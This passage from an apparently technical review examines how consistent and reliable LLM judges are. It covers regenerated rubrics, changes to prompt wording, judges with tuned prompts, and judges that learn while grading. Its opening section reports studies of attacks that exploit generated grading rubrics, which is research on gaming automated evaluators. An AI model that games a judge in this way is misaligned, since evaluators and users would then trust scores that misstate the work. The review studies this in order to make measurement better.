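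The exploit rate is the share of environments in which this happens, so lower is better. It ranged from 8% to 26% across eleven generators on 150 environments. The resampling test used a harder set of 45 environments, and three generators wrote several new rubrics for each.

| Generator | New rubrics per environment | Original exploit rate | Average with new rubrics | Environments with mixed verdicts |
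|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 71% | 63.3% | 27 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 96% | 81.5% | 7 of 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 98% | 82.2% | 12 of 45 |

All three rates fell, but this doesn't mean a single rubric generally makes a generator look worse than it is. The researchers chose these environments because at least two of three reference generators had failed on them. If some of those failures were bad luck, new rubrics would fail less often. Rates of 96% and 98% also could hardly have risen.

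The difference between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 remained after resampling, unlike the smaller one between Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.8's rate was 18.1 points lower than Sonnet 4.6's, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 27.8 points.

Opus 4.8 had mixed verdicts in 27 environments, where an attack succeeded on some of the six rubrics and failed on others. As with repeat gradings, more attempts give more chances for a mixed result, so this number isn't directly comparable with the 7 and 12 for the other models. The environments also differed in difficulty, since about 42 would have had mixed verdicts if all of them had the same 63.3% chance of exploitation.

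*ImpossibleRubrics* concludes that the choice of rubric determines the verdict in these 27 environments. That seems too strong, because the attacker, the judge and the oracle can also vary between attempts. When the researchers repeated the scoring with identical rubrics, the verdict changed in 3 of 22 environments. If that noise were spread evenly, 16 or 17 of the 45 environments would have mixed verdicts after six attempts on one unchanged rubric. Three changes are too few for a precise estimate, but noise could account for many of the 27.

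The honest answer allows a more direct test because its text never changes. With another generator, GPT-5.6-sol, new rubrics at first seemed to move the honest answer's score 2.8 to 5.0 times as much as repeat scoring did. When the sample grew from 10 environments to 20, the ratio fell to between 1.8 and 2.2 and was no longer statistically significant. The result points in the same direction as the coding study but is much weaker evidence.

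The number of exploited environments among the same 20 was nearly constant across the three rubrics (7, 7 and 6), although three environments changed verdict. Here too, repeat noise of the size above could produce about four such changes even if the rubrics had no effect.

Changing the oracle, the model that checks for violations, affected the exploit rate more than resampling did. Even with the same rubrics, answers and judge's scores, the rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the oracle, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol.

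### Rubrics learned from a dataset

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, repeated their method with five random seeds and found very little variation. The method derives a set of criteria from pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, rather than writing a rubric for each task. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that explain the preference, and a judge uses them to pick the better answer. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The software then selects a set of criteria that overlap as little as possible.

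After 70 pairs, this produced about 60 criteria, which the model grouped under five headings, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the user's requirements. The judge used this same rubric for every item in four benchmarks that test whether a judge can pick the better answer.

For the seed test, Xie and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times, each time with a different sample of pairs. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark averaged 82.15% with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, compared with 75.62% without a rubric. Across two judges and four benchmarks, the standard deviations were between 0.18 and 0.38 points. In this test, the improvement from the rubric on RewardBench2 didn't depend on which sample of pairs the method used.

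This is consistent with the coding study, which also found stable averages. Xie and colleagues report only the accuracy over each benchmark, not whether the five rubrics led to the same choices. Two judges that are each right on 82% of items could disagree on as many as 36% if they make their mistakes on different items.

Several features of the method should also make its results steadier. Each rubric draws on 70 examples, and general criteria such as factual accuracy are likely to turn up in any sample. The judge only has to pick the better answer, so a rubric that is too strict with every answer may not change the judge's choice. On three of the four benchmarks, each item's result is a majority vote over five or ten judgments.

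The learned rubrics still added variation. In all eight combinations of judge and benchmark, the standard deviation across the five runs was 2.0 to 2.4 times as large as without a rubric. The standard deviations were tiny because each run's result was averaged over a whole benchmark.

*Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (2026) found similar stability for rubrics optimized from graded student answers. Across three data splits, average agreement with human grades on one test question was between 0.779 and 0.787, with standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.020. These rubrics were specific to one question, but the method fitted them to human grades, which a generator that reads only a bug report does not have.

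### What one generated rubric can support

A single generated rubric shows which of two patches met more of its criteria, and anyone can read the criteria and check the verdicts. A large gap is also fairly good evidence that one patch is better, because new rubrics usually still separate a patch that does most of what the task requires from one that does little. A lead of 0.05 on one task is much weaker evidence, because a patch's score typically changes by more than twice that much under a new rubric.

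One rubric per task can also support conclusions about averages over many tasks. Gerek and colleagues ranked fifteen coding systems by the rubric scores of their failing patches, and the order closely matched the ranking by share of tasks solved (rank correlation 0.968). The broad order would probably stay the same under new rubrics, because random errors largely cancel over hundreds of tasks. But they didn't repeat the ranking with new rubrics, so we don't know whether systems with adjacent ranks would swap places.

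Claims about small groups of tasks are less well supported. Gerek and colleagues suggest grouping the failed criteria to find out, for example, whether an agent tends to break existing behavior in a company's billing module, or whether a cheaper model is good enough for small fixes there. But such a module might supply only a handful of tasks, and the choice of rubric matters most when there are few tasks. Before acting on such a pattern, a team should check that it also appears with newly written rubrics.

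Generating new rubrics with the same generator won't reveal a bias that all the rubrics share. In the main study, passing patches that resembled the official fix scored 0.872 on average, while those written differently scored 0.777. The gap was widest for criteria about which files and functions to change. Two of the fifteen systems wrote patches that were noticeably closer to the official fixes than the others, so a preference for such patches could help some systems more than others. However, some of the score gap may reflect real differences in quality.

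The figure of 0.0814 comes from one generator, one judge and three rubrics per task. Sphinx supplied 44% of the sampled tasks but only 9% of the full benchmark. The benchmark's official fixes are also small, changing a median of seven lines. Rubrics for larger tasks might differ more because there are more requirements to choose from, though longer rubrics could offset this. Switching generators could also produce a larger shift than running the same one again. Chen and colleagues cite GER-Eval, a 2026 study which found that generated rubrics are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models. The figure also excludes the agent's own variation, because all the patches were fixed in advance.

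## Experiments that change the wording of prompts

A locked rubric removes one source of variation, but the judge still receives the rubric inside a prompt, and the agent has its own prompt. An evaluator may reword either prompt between runs while keeping it fixed within each run. A shift in scores means something different in each case, because rewording the judge's prompt changes how the evaluation measures the work, while rewording the agent's prompt changes the work itself.

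### Eight sets of instructions for one judge

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, 253 about coding and 247 about mathematics, in which a judge compares two models' answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) kept the same pair of answers to each request, one from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini, and changed only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1.

The instructions vary in three ways, giving eight setups. Under Arena-Hard's criteria, the judge first writes its own answer and then considers errors, helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity, while the alternative criteria put accuracy first. The judge either explains its reasoning before the verdict or returns only a label. The prompt either doesn't describe the task or calls it coding assistance, which is wrong for the mathematics requests. Each change alters several sentences. For example, the label-only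 version of Arena-Hard's criteria also drops the instructions to write an answer first and to correct mistakes.

The judge received each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and returned one of five verdicts each time. Yorke coded the verdicts from -2 to 2 and averaged the two for each pair. A positive average is a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one is a loss and zero is a tie. The total score is the average over all requests, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are even. Yorke ran the default setup three times and the others twice, all on one day, with a fixed model version at temperature zero.

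The three default runs gave total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. However, an average of 21.2% of requests changed outcome between any two runs, even though the answers and instructions were identical.

### Subtracting ordinary disagreement

To isolate the effect of new instructions, Yorke subtracts the disagreement that reruns produce by themselves:

$$E = F_{\text{between}} - \frac{F_{\text{default}} + F_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

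Here $F_{\text{between}}$ is the share of requests whose outcome differs between a default run and a run with the new instructions. $F_{\text{default}}$ is the share that differs between two default runs, and $F_{\text{new}}$ is the share that differs between two runs with the new instructions. For the label-only setup, the excess is $41.6 - (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2$ percentage points.

| Change to the default instructions | Change in total score | Different outcome | Own rerun disagreement | Excess (points) |
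|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | -0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Label only | -4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first and label only | -3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

A short derivation shows what the excess measures. For one request, let $p_k$ be the probability of outcome $k$ (win, tie or loss) under the default instructions and $q_k$ the probability under the new ones. Two independent default runs disagree with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, and one run of each setup disagrees with probability $1 - \sum_k p_k q_k$. Putting these into the formula gives

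$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The expected excess is therefore zero only if the new instructions leave every probability unchanged. Because the differences are squared, a sizable shift on close calls can produce only a small excess. If a request goes from 60% wins and 40% ties to 40% wins and 60% ties, the excess is only 4 points.

A setup that is only more consistent than the default also produces an excess. If the default gives 60% wins and 40% ties and the new instructions always give a tie, the excess is 36 points. Yorke reasonably counts this as part of the effect, since the judge does behave differently. Subtracting only the default setup's disagreement still leaves an excess of 20.5 points for the label-only setup and 5.7 for accuracy first, but the effect of the coding description is no longer distinguishable from zero. Most of the description's original effect came from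 the mathematics requests, for which it was false.

### Similar totals, different outcomes

The accuracy-first criteria moved the total score by half a point, no more than a rerun does, but the share of requests that changed outcome was 6.7 percentage points higher than with reruns. The total barely moves because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Between the first two default runs, 105 requests changed outcome, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini. Of the 496 requests with complete verdicts, 131 kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

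Results changed most often on close calls, as they do for items near a pass mark. A rerun of the default setup changed the result for 43.4% of the requests that a separate run had scored as ties, but for only about 5% of those with the two widest margins. Yorke chose two models known to be almost evenly matched, so a less evenly matched pair would probably produce fewer changes.

A total score that is stable to within a point can show which of two models is better when their scores are far apart, but it is less reliable for ranking models with close scores. The three default runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. A developer who uses individual verdicts, for example to find tasks on which a new version of an agent got worse, would need to have each task judged several times.

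The accuracy-first, label-only instructions were the most repeatable, with 2.0% of outcomes changing on a rerun. But 52.7% of requests ended in ties under these instructions, compared with 18.5% under the default. A tie can also mean that the judge favored whichever answer came first, since the two verdicts then cancel. The extra repeatability may come from the judge distinguishing less between the answers.

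Yorke could verify the judges' verdicts only on a few requests whose answers could be checked. In one of these, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three of the request's examples and o3-mini's passed them all. The accuracy-first judge chose o3-mini's program. The default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win in May but chose o3-mini's program when Yorke repeated the run in August, so this case doesn't show that the accuracy-first criteria were better.

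### Small edits and a reversed effect

Editing a prompt can change scores even when the criteria stay the same. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built LLM Jury-on-Demand, a system that selects the judges most likely to agree with human experts on each item. To test its sensitivity to prompt wording, they deleted the list of valid scores from the prompt for rating how complete a summary is. About 30% of the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed by one point.

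Li and colleagues nevertheless call the system highly robust to such edits. On 439 of 495 items, the edits did not change whether one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human score, and on average 3.5 of the 4 selected judges stayed the same. The first measure is lenient because it counts an item as stable if both scores were wrong, even by different amounts. The comparison also has no rerun with the original prompt, so part of the 30% may be ordinary disagreement between runs.

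*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies judges of agents that call software tools. The judge rates whether the agent chose the right tools, gave them the right arguments, called them in the right order and covered the whole request. A program computes the same four ratings by comparing the calls with a verified solution. Alignment is 100% if the judge's ratings match the program's exactly.

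The researchers compared a structured prompt, which defines each of the four ratings, with a free-form prompt. When Qwen3-32B judged the work of Llama-3.3-70B, the structured prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged the work of the much weaker SmolLM3-3B, the structured prompt raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. Although that drop is small, it shows that evaluators shouldn't assume a prompt tested on one judge and agent will help with another. Both the judge and the agent differed between the tests, so we can't tell which caused the difference in results.

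Another of their experiments shows how a judge's prompt can favor some agents. Under the standard prompt, judges without access to the verified solution started from full marks. Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks and averaged the results over six judges on hard requests. Alignment rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points for the three strongest models' work, but by 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B's and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B's. The researchers conclude that the original starting point gave weak models credit for incorrect calls. Such a default narrows the measured gap between strong and weak agents, even if the evaluator uses the same prompt for all of them.

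### How DSPy builds and selects a prompt

Developers often tune the prompt of the system they are testing, and DSPy is a widely used framework that automates this. The developer specifies each step's input and output, such as a question and an answer, and supplies examples and a scoring function. DSPy builds a prompt template with places for an instruction and worked examples. An optimizer then searches for the text that scores best.

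*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) uses two of DSPy's optimizers. The first, BFRS, runs the model on training questions and saves the attempts that score well as possible worked examples. It then picks up to three at random, inserts them into the prompt and measures accuracy on separate validation questions. After 16 trials, it returns the prompt with the highest accuracy. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it had 358 questions for training and 90 for validation.

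The second optimizer, MIPROv2, also has a language model write candidate instructions, based on a summary of the data and the results so far. Over 13 trials, it uses the earlier results to choose which combination of instruction and examples to try next. Neither optimizer has access to the test questions.

### Prompts that change the rankings

Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks covering general reasoning, school mathematics and medicine. HELM is an evaluation framework that normally gives every model the same simple prompt. The researchers compared that prompt with DSPy's plain template, a version of the template that has the model reason step by step, and prompts from the two optimizers.

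Using each model's best prompt out of the five raised average accuracy by about 6 percentage points and changed the model rankings on five of the seven benchmarks. The table gives the accuracy of three pairs of models that changed places.

| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3 Mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 79.7 / 76.2 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
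| GSM8K | GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3 Mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.2 | 35.3 / 34.7 |

Some of these leads are within the margin of error, but the loss of o3 Mini's 13-point lead on MedCalc-Bench exceeds it. That lead probably disappeared because o3 Mini reasons before it answers regardless of the prompt, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the mode tested, did so only with the step-by-step prompt.

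All three pairs also changed order under the step-by-step prompt, which was the same for every model. Average accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with DSPy's plain template and 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning, and the optimizers raised it only to 66.3%. The study is therefore strong evidence that rankings depend on the prompt, but weaker evidence that each model needs its own prompt.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found larger changes in rank when they tuned instructions separately for each of five models from 2024, using three public datasets and five from the software company SAP. Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after tuning averaged 0.23, so roughly four in ten pairs of models changed order. For three public datasets on which they also tuned the worked examples, tau averaged 0.36. Neither they nor Aali and colleagues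 repeated the search, so part of the change may be due to which prompts the optimizer happened to find. With only five models, a few close scores can also lower tau a lot.

A prompt change that improves results on one task can worsen them on another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added the same general rules to the prompts for different tasks. With these rules, Qwen 2.5, a small model run locally, improved from 4 to 22 passes out of 30 on extracting structured data but fell from 26 to 9 out of 30 on answering questions from supplied documents. Llama 3, another small model, improved slightly on the same questions, from 19 to 22. Commey ran each test only once, but both of Qwen 2.5's changes are well beyond what chance would produce in 30 tests.

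### The same prompt or the same tuning budget

Evaluators disagree about which prompts make a comparison between models fair. Some give every model the same prompt. HELM's developers chose simple prompts because they wanted models to work without "model-specific incantations". *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, similarly uses each benchmark's original prompt where there is one and otherwise a standard prompt from HELM or another common framework. Such tests measure how well models follow instructions that nobody adapted to them.

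The objection is that every prompt favors some models over others. HELM's prompt favored o3 Mini on MedCalc-Bench because it didn't elicit reasoning from the other models. Using a prompt tuned for one model doesn't solve this. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned on Jev 1.13 improved all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. The prompt tuned on Flash Lite gave the largest gain on Flash Lite itself but made five other models worse. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) also found that a tuned prompt helped most on the model used for tuning, and that hand-written prompts sometimes did better on others.

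One argument for giving every model the same prompt is that many users write one prompt and never tune it, so sensitivity to wording is a real weakness of a model. Testing every model on several shared prompts and reporting the spread makes the results depend less on any single wording. Aali and colleagues recommend that public leaderboards report performance under multiple prompts.

The other position is that prompts should be tuned separately for each model, using the same optimizer, examples and number of trials. Sadjoli and colleagues defend per-model tuning for developers choosing a model for an application, because they will tune the prompt before deploying it anyway. This kind of test measures how well a model performs after a stated amount of tuning. Cost is a minor obstacle, since the most expensive optimization run in Aali and colleagues' study cost less than $10.

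The objection to tuning each model's prompt with an optimizer is that the score then depends on both the model and the optimizer, and an equal budget doesn't guarantee equal benefit. An optimizer may suit one model better or find a good prompt for it by luck. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 tuning configurations for two judge models. Only two configurations were among the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost for both models.

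Evaluators can measure how much results vary with prompt tuning by repeating the prompt search with different random seeds, trying a second optimizer, and testing on questions not used in the tuning. A developer choosing a model cares about the combined performance of the model and its tuned prompt. But a claim that one model is more capable than another needs to hold under more than one tuning procedure.

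Several shared prompts seem the better default for a public leaderboard, provided that at least one has the models reason step by step. Such prompts captured nearly all the average gain in Aali and colleagues' study, and anyone can rerun them without repeating a search. Tuning the prompt for each candidate is more informative when choosing a model for one application.

### How tuning a judge's prompt can overfit

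An evaluator can also tune the judge's prompt, using answers that people have already graded. The search keeps the prompt that agrees best with those grades, and some of that agreement is luck. Suppose 16 candidate prompts would all agree with experts on 80% of answers in the long run, and the evaluator tests each on 50 graded answers. The standard error of each result is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

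The highest of 16 independent results is on average about 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so the winning prompt would appear to agree with the experts about 90% of the time, but would agree on only 80% of new answers. With 500 graded answers, its apparent agreement would be only about 83%. In practice, the candidate prompts are tested on the same examples, which makes their results more alike and the exaggeration smaller.

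The search can also select a prompt that is worse than the original. If most of the bad answers in the sample happen to be short, a prompt that penalizes short answers will score well in tuning but misjudge good short answers elsewhere. The GEPA search that Gerek and colleagues used to select their rubric generator's instructions has similar risks.

The worst result in Aali and colleagues' study may have come from optimizing the tested system's prompt on too few examples. For MMLU-Pro, the optimizers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions. The prompt that MIPROv2 wrote for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test, compared with 64.7% for HELM's prompt and 68.5% for the step-by-step prompt.

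For judges, the broadest comparison is a RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), which tested five grading methods with five judge models on four sets of expert-graded work. The simplest method put the experts' rubric into one prompt. The other four had a model rewrite the rubric, judged listed items one at a time, split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, or tuned the prompt with DSPy.

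Expert grades were scarce, so the researchers tuned on synthetic answers. One model wrote an answer meant to deserve a particular score, and a second model graded it. They kept the answer only if the two scores matched and it wasn't too similar to existing answers. An expert then corrected any grades that looked wrong. The table gives some of the results as the average distance from the experts' scores, where 0 is an exact match and 1 is the full length of the scale.

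| Graded work | Judge | Experts' rubric | Tuned with DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.333 |
| Responses to harmful requests | GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.469 |
| Responses to harmful requests | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.114 | 0.116 |
| Biology answers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| Logs of agents on a biology task | GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.188 |

The tuned prompt had the larger error in 19 of the 20 combinations of judge and dataset, though in several the difference was negligible. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku on the biology answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that the prompts overfitted the synthetic answers, which probably didn't resemble the real ones closely enough.

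Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but it may not be the only one. After tuning, four of the five judges had the same average error on the agents' logs, 0.188, and their significance test results matched to four decimal places. Different models rarely make identical mistakes, so the tuned prompt may have led all four to give nearly every log the same score. In that case, the problem would be a faulty prompt rather than overfitting. The results are a good reason to check a tuned judge against expert grades, but they don't show that tuning generally makes judges worse.

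Kleinkop and colleagues tuned judges' prompts on human ratings of customer-service conversations, then changed the mix of good and bad conversations. They didn't update the prompts for about 50 conversations on either side of the change, so the same prompt graded both groups. In one set of runs, before the change, a GPT judge's median error was 58.0% lower with a tuned rubric than with the untuned prompt. Just after the change, it was 12.1% higher with the tuned rubric. The advantage over the untuned prompt shrank in all twelve configurations. They call this consistent with specialization to the earlier ratings but don't claim to have proved overfitting.

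With only the text of a tuned prompt, a reader can repeat the grading but can't judge how far to trust the reported agreement with experts. That requires knowing which graded examples the prompt search used, who or what graded them, and whether any also appeared in the test. A report should also name the optimizer, the model that proposed the revisions, the scoring function, the number of candidates and the random seed, because another team needs these to rerun the search and see whether it finds an equally good prompt. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a testbed that saves each prompt variant with a hash, requires a baseline prompt beside it, and stores the optimization target with the result. The paper's reason for storing the target is that one rewritten description had opposite effects on different deployments of the models tested.

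## Judges that retrieve examples or revise their instructions while grading

Some judges change their prompt as they grade, unlike those whose prompt is tuned before the test and then fixed. They look up past cases that resemble the current one or rewrite their instructions every few cases. Two agents in the same run can therefore be graded by different standards, even though the evaluator changed nothing between them.

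### Adding graded examples to the prompt

The simplest of these judges stores past cases with their expert grades. For each new output, the software converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the stored cases with the closest embeddings and copies them into the judge's prompt. Only the examples change between outputs, while the judge model and its general instructions stay the same.

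Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a tool of this kind in MLflow, an open-source platform for developing and testing AI systems. When an expert explains why a verdict was wrong, MemAlign stores the case as an example and has a model extract a general rule, such as "always prefer certified views over raw tables" for judging database queries. Every later prompt contains all the rules but only the examples most similar to the case being judged, five in Databricks' tests.

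Adapting a judge with MemAlign to as many as 50 corrected cases took about 40 seconds and cost $0.03, compared with 9 to 85 minutes and $1 to $5 for prompt optimizers. On new cases, the adapted judges were about as accurate as judges with optimized prompts, or more accurate. Looking up examples can add as much as a second to the grading of each output. At the same company, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues used MemAlign for judges that grade a coding agent's notebooks. With about 50 labeled examples, the judges' error fell by 74% to 89% on the three dimensions where they had disagreed most with experts.

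The judges were most accurate on cases already in the store, often exceeding 90%. This is useful in daily operation but can bias a comparison between agents. If experts mostly corrected agent A's outputs, the store contains A's typical mistakes, and the judge may catch them more reliably than agent B's.

An example may affect a judge's scores even when it is irrelevant to the question being graded. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had a judge score four answers to each question in RewardBench 2, where the best answer should get the highest score. Accuracy was 71.7% without an example. Showing the judge one good answer to a different question, with its score, raised accuracy to 72.4%, whether or not the two questions were of the same type. Showing it a bad answer instead raised accuracy to 73.8%. These gains are no larger than the margin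 of error, about two points, and they disappeared when the judge scored every answer eight times. Lail and Markham suggest that the example gives the judge a reference point for its scale rather than relevant knowledge.

In that experiment, all four answers to a question shared the same example, so any shift in the scale would largely cancel when the answers are compared. It would not cancel if the software looked up examples separately for each output. In the Django case, the search might return three harshly graded patches for one agent's patch and three leniently graded ones for the other's. Searching by the bug report alone gives both patches the same examples.

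### Writing a rubric from the rubrics of similar questions

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) uses retrieval before grading, to write the rubric. It draws on a store of questions with human-written rubrics. For each new question, it retrieves the stored questions with the closest embeddings, 20 for HealthBench and 5 for the smaller ResearchRubrics, and puts them in a prompt with their rubrics. The model Qwen3-14B then writes a new rubric in which each criterion adds points for good behavior or subtracts points for bad behavior. A judge checks every criterion, adds up the points of those that apply and divides by the total of the positive points.

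Dhole tested this on 300 HealthBench questions, grading physicians' answers with both the generated rubrics and physician-written ones. The similarity score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the criteria match in meaning.

| Examples in the generator's prompt | Similarity to physicians' criteria | Rank correlation with physicians' rubric scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
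| None | 0.521 | 0.426 | -0.035 |
| Random questions | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Similar questions, with reasoning | 0.558 | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| Similar questions, without reasoning | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |

The average score under the physicians' rubrics was 0.366. Retrieval also reduced the share of the physicians' criteria that had no close match in the generated rubric, from 56.4% to 41.2%. The share of generated criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell from 55.7% to 41.6%. Dhole calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but a criterion can be reasonable even if the physicians didn't list it.

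Comparing retrieval against using no examples overstates the value of retrieval. The generator appears to have used reasoning with the random examples, so the closest comparison is with the third row, where the correlation is only 0.03 higher. With 300 questions, that difference could be due to chance. Turning off reasoning raised the correlation by another 0.05.

Examples probably help partly because the model learns from them that negative points are for bad behavior. One question came from someone in labor at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The rubric written without examples subtracts 5 points if the answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", which is good behavior. Four other criteria have the same error. The rubric's positive and negative points each add up to 17, so an answer that did everything right would score 0. Errors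 like these would explain an average score below zero, and even random examples correct most of them.

Retrieval made the rubrics more redundant, raising the share of criterion pairs that overlapped from 12.6% to 17.0%, or from 48.5% to 66.3% with a looser definition of overlap. In the rubric for the labor question, an answer earns 10 points for stressing a transfer to a better-equipped hospital and 10 for stressing rapid escalation to one, and it loses 10 if it fails to stress the transfer. An answer that leaves out the transfer could therefore lose 30 points out of 57, or 0.53 of the scale. The physicians' rubric for this question also has two 10-point criteria about transfer and a 10-point penalty, out of 75 points, so the redundancy in the generated rubric may come from the physicians.

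A RubricRAG rubric depends on the question and the store of rubrics, but not on the outputs being graded or on what the judge graded before. Two agents can therefore share a rubric, and the order of grading doesn't matter. But if someone adds rubrics to the store, the 20 nearest questions may change, and the generator may then write a different rubric for the same question. Dhole doesn't report generating several rubrics per question under one setup, so how much they would vary is unknown.

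### Rewriting the instructions after every four cases

Learning While Evaluating (LWE) carries lessons from one case to the next. Judges that do this are still rare. You et al. found in their survey that most judges with memory use it only within a single evaluation.

Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, designed LWE for choosing the better of two answers. It maintains a meta-prompt, which is a set of instructions for writing instructions, and goes through the cases one at a time:

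1. Using the current meta-prompt, the model writes an evaluation prompt for this case, with its own criteria and steps.
2. The model follows that prompt and picks an answer.
3. The model reviews its verdict, rates it from 1 to 5 and writes one to three tips for future prompts.
4. After every four cases, the model rewrites the meta-prompt using the feedback it has collected. If the meta-prompt grows beyond 10,000 characters, the model shortens it to about half.

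The judge grades the first four cases under the original meta-prompt and the thousandth case after 249 rewrites. No step uses a correct answer, so the judge learns only from its own opinion of its verdicts. It could easily turn a mistaken opinion into a rule for every later case.

One rewrite can change what a judge is instructed to check. In an example from Jwa and colleagues, the meta-prompt included an instruction to check each answer for calculation errors. The next rewrite removed that instruction and added one to penalize exaggerations and omissions, probably because the model is instructed not to repeat existing tips when it rewrites the prompt. The same mathematics question would therefore get a judge with explicit instructions to look for calculation errors if it were graded just before this rewrite, but not just after.

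Selective LWE limits the rewriting to difficult cases. A judge with a fixed prompt first grades each case twice, swapping the order of the two answers the second time. If it picks the same answer both times, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the case goes through LWE.

### What the learning judges gained

Jwa and colleagues tested these methods with GPT-4.1 on 1,247 cases from VL-RewardBench and 1,000 from Multimodal RewardBench. Each case has an image, a question and two answers. One method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, retrieves similar earlier cases and has the model write itself a memory note before each verdict. The table gives accuracy and consistency in percent, and cost relative to the fixed prompt.

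| Method | VL accuracy | VL consistency | Multimodal accuracy | Multimodal consistency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 62.9 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 1.0 |
| Case-specific prompt, no learning | 66.1 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 2.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 69.8 | 86.8 | 81.1 | 90.1 | 12.9 |
| LWE | 74.5 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 84.6 | 10.9 |
| Selective LWE | 67.6 | 94.0 | 83.6 | 94.7 | 3.9 |

The method in the second row writes a prompt for each case but never updates the meta-prompt, so comparing LWE with it isolates the effect of learning. LWE scored 8.4 points higher on VL-RewardBench and 1.6 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench. Only VL-RewardBench therefore provides evidence that learning from every case makes this judge more accurate.

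"Consistency" here is the share of cases in which the judge picks the same answer after the two answers swap places. It doesn't measure whether the judge would give the same verdict in another run. A judge could score 100% in both runs and still change its verdict on a third of the cases from one run to the next.

Selective LWE also starts with an advantage on this measure because it keeps every case that was already consistent. On VL-RewardBench, 999 of the 1,247 cases were consistent before any learning. Full LWE, which isn't guaranteed to keep those cases consistent, was barely more consistent than the fixed prompt on that benchmark and less consistent on the other.

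Keeping those cases also preserves the fixed prompt's mistakes, because it was consistently wrong on 340 of the 999. Even if Selective LWE had judged all of the remaining 248 cases correctly, its accuracy would have been 72.7%, still below full LWE's.

### The same cases in three random orders

The results for LWE and Selective LWE are averages over three runs, each with the cases in a different random order. An appendix gives the accuracy of each run.

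| Method and judge | Benchmark | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWE, GPT-4.1 | VL | 74.6 | 71.3 | 77.6 |
| LWE, GPT-4.1 | Multimodal | 80.3 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Selective LWE, GPT-4.1 | VL | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| Selective LWE, GPT-4.1 | Multimodal | 83.8 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Selective LWE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VL | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Selective LWE, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Multimodal | 84.1 | 83.7 | 79.1 |

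Jwa and colleagues conclude that the results hold across orders. That conclusion is reasonable for Selective LWE with GPT-4.1, although most of its verdicts come from the fixed prompt and so can't depend on the order. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, more than half of the cases were inconsistent and went through LWE, and the runs on Multimodal RewardBench differed by as much as 5 points.

For full LWE on VL-RewardBench, the best and worst orders are 6.3 points apart, more than half of the method's average gain over the fixed prompt. Independent changes in individual verdicts are unlikely to explain this gap, because even if 30% of the verdicts had differed at random between two runs, the expected difference in accuracy would be only about 1.6 points.

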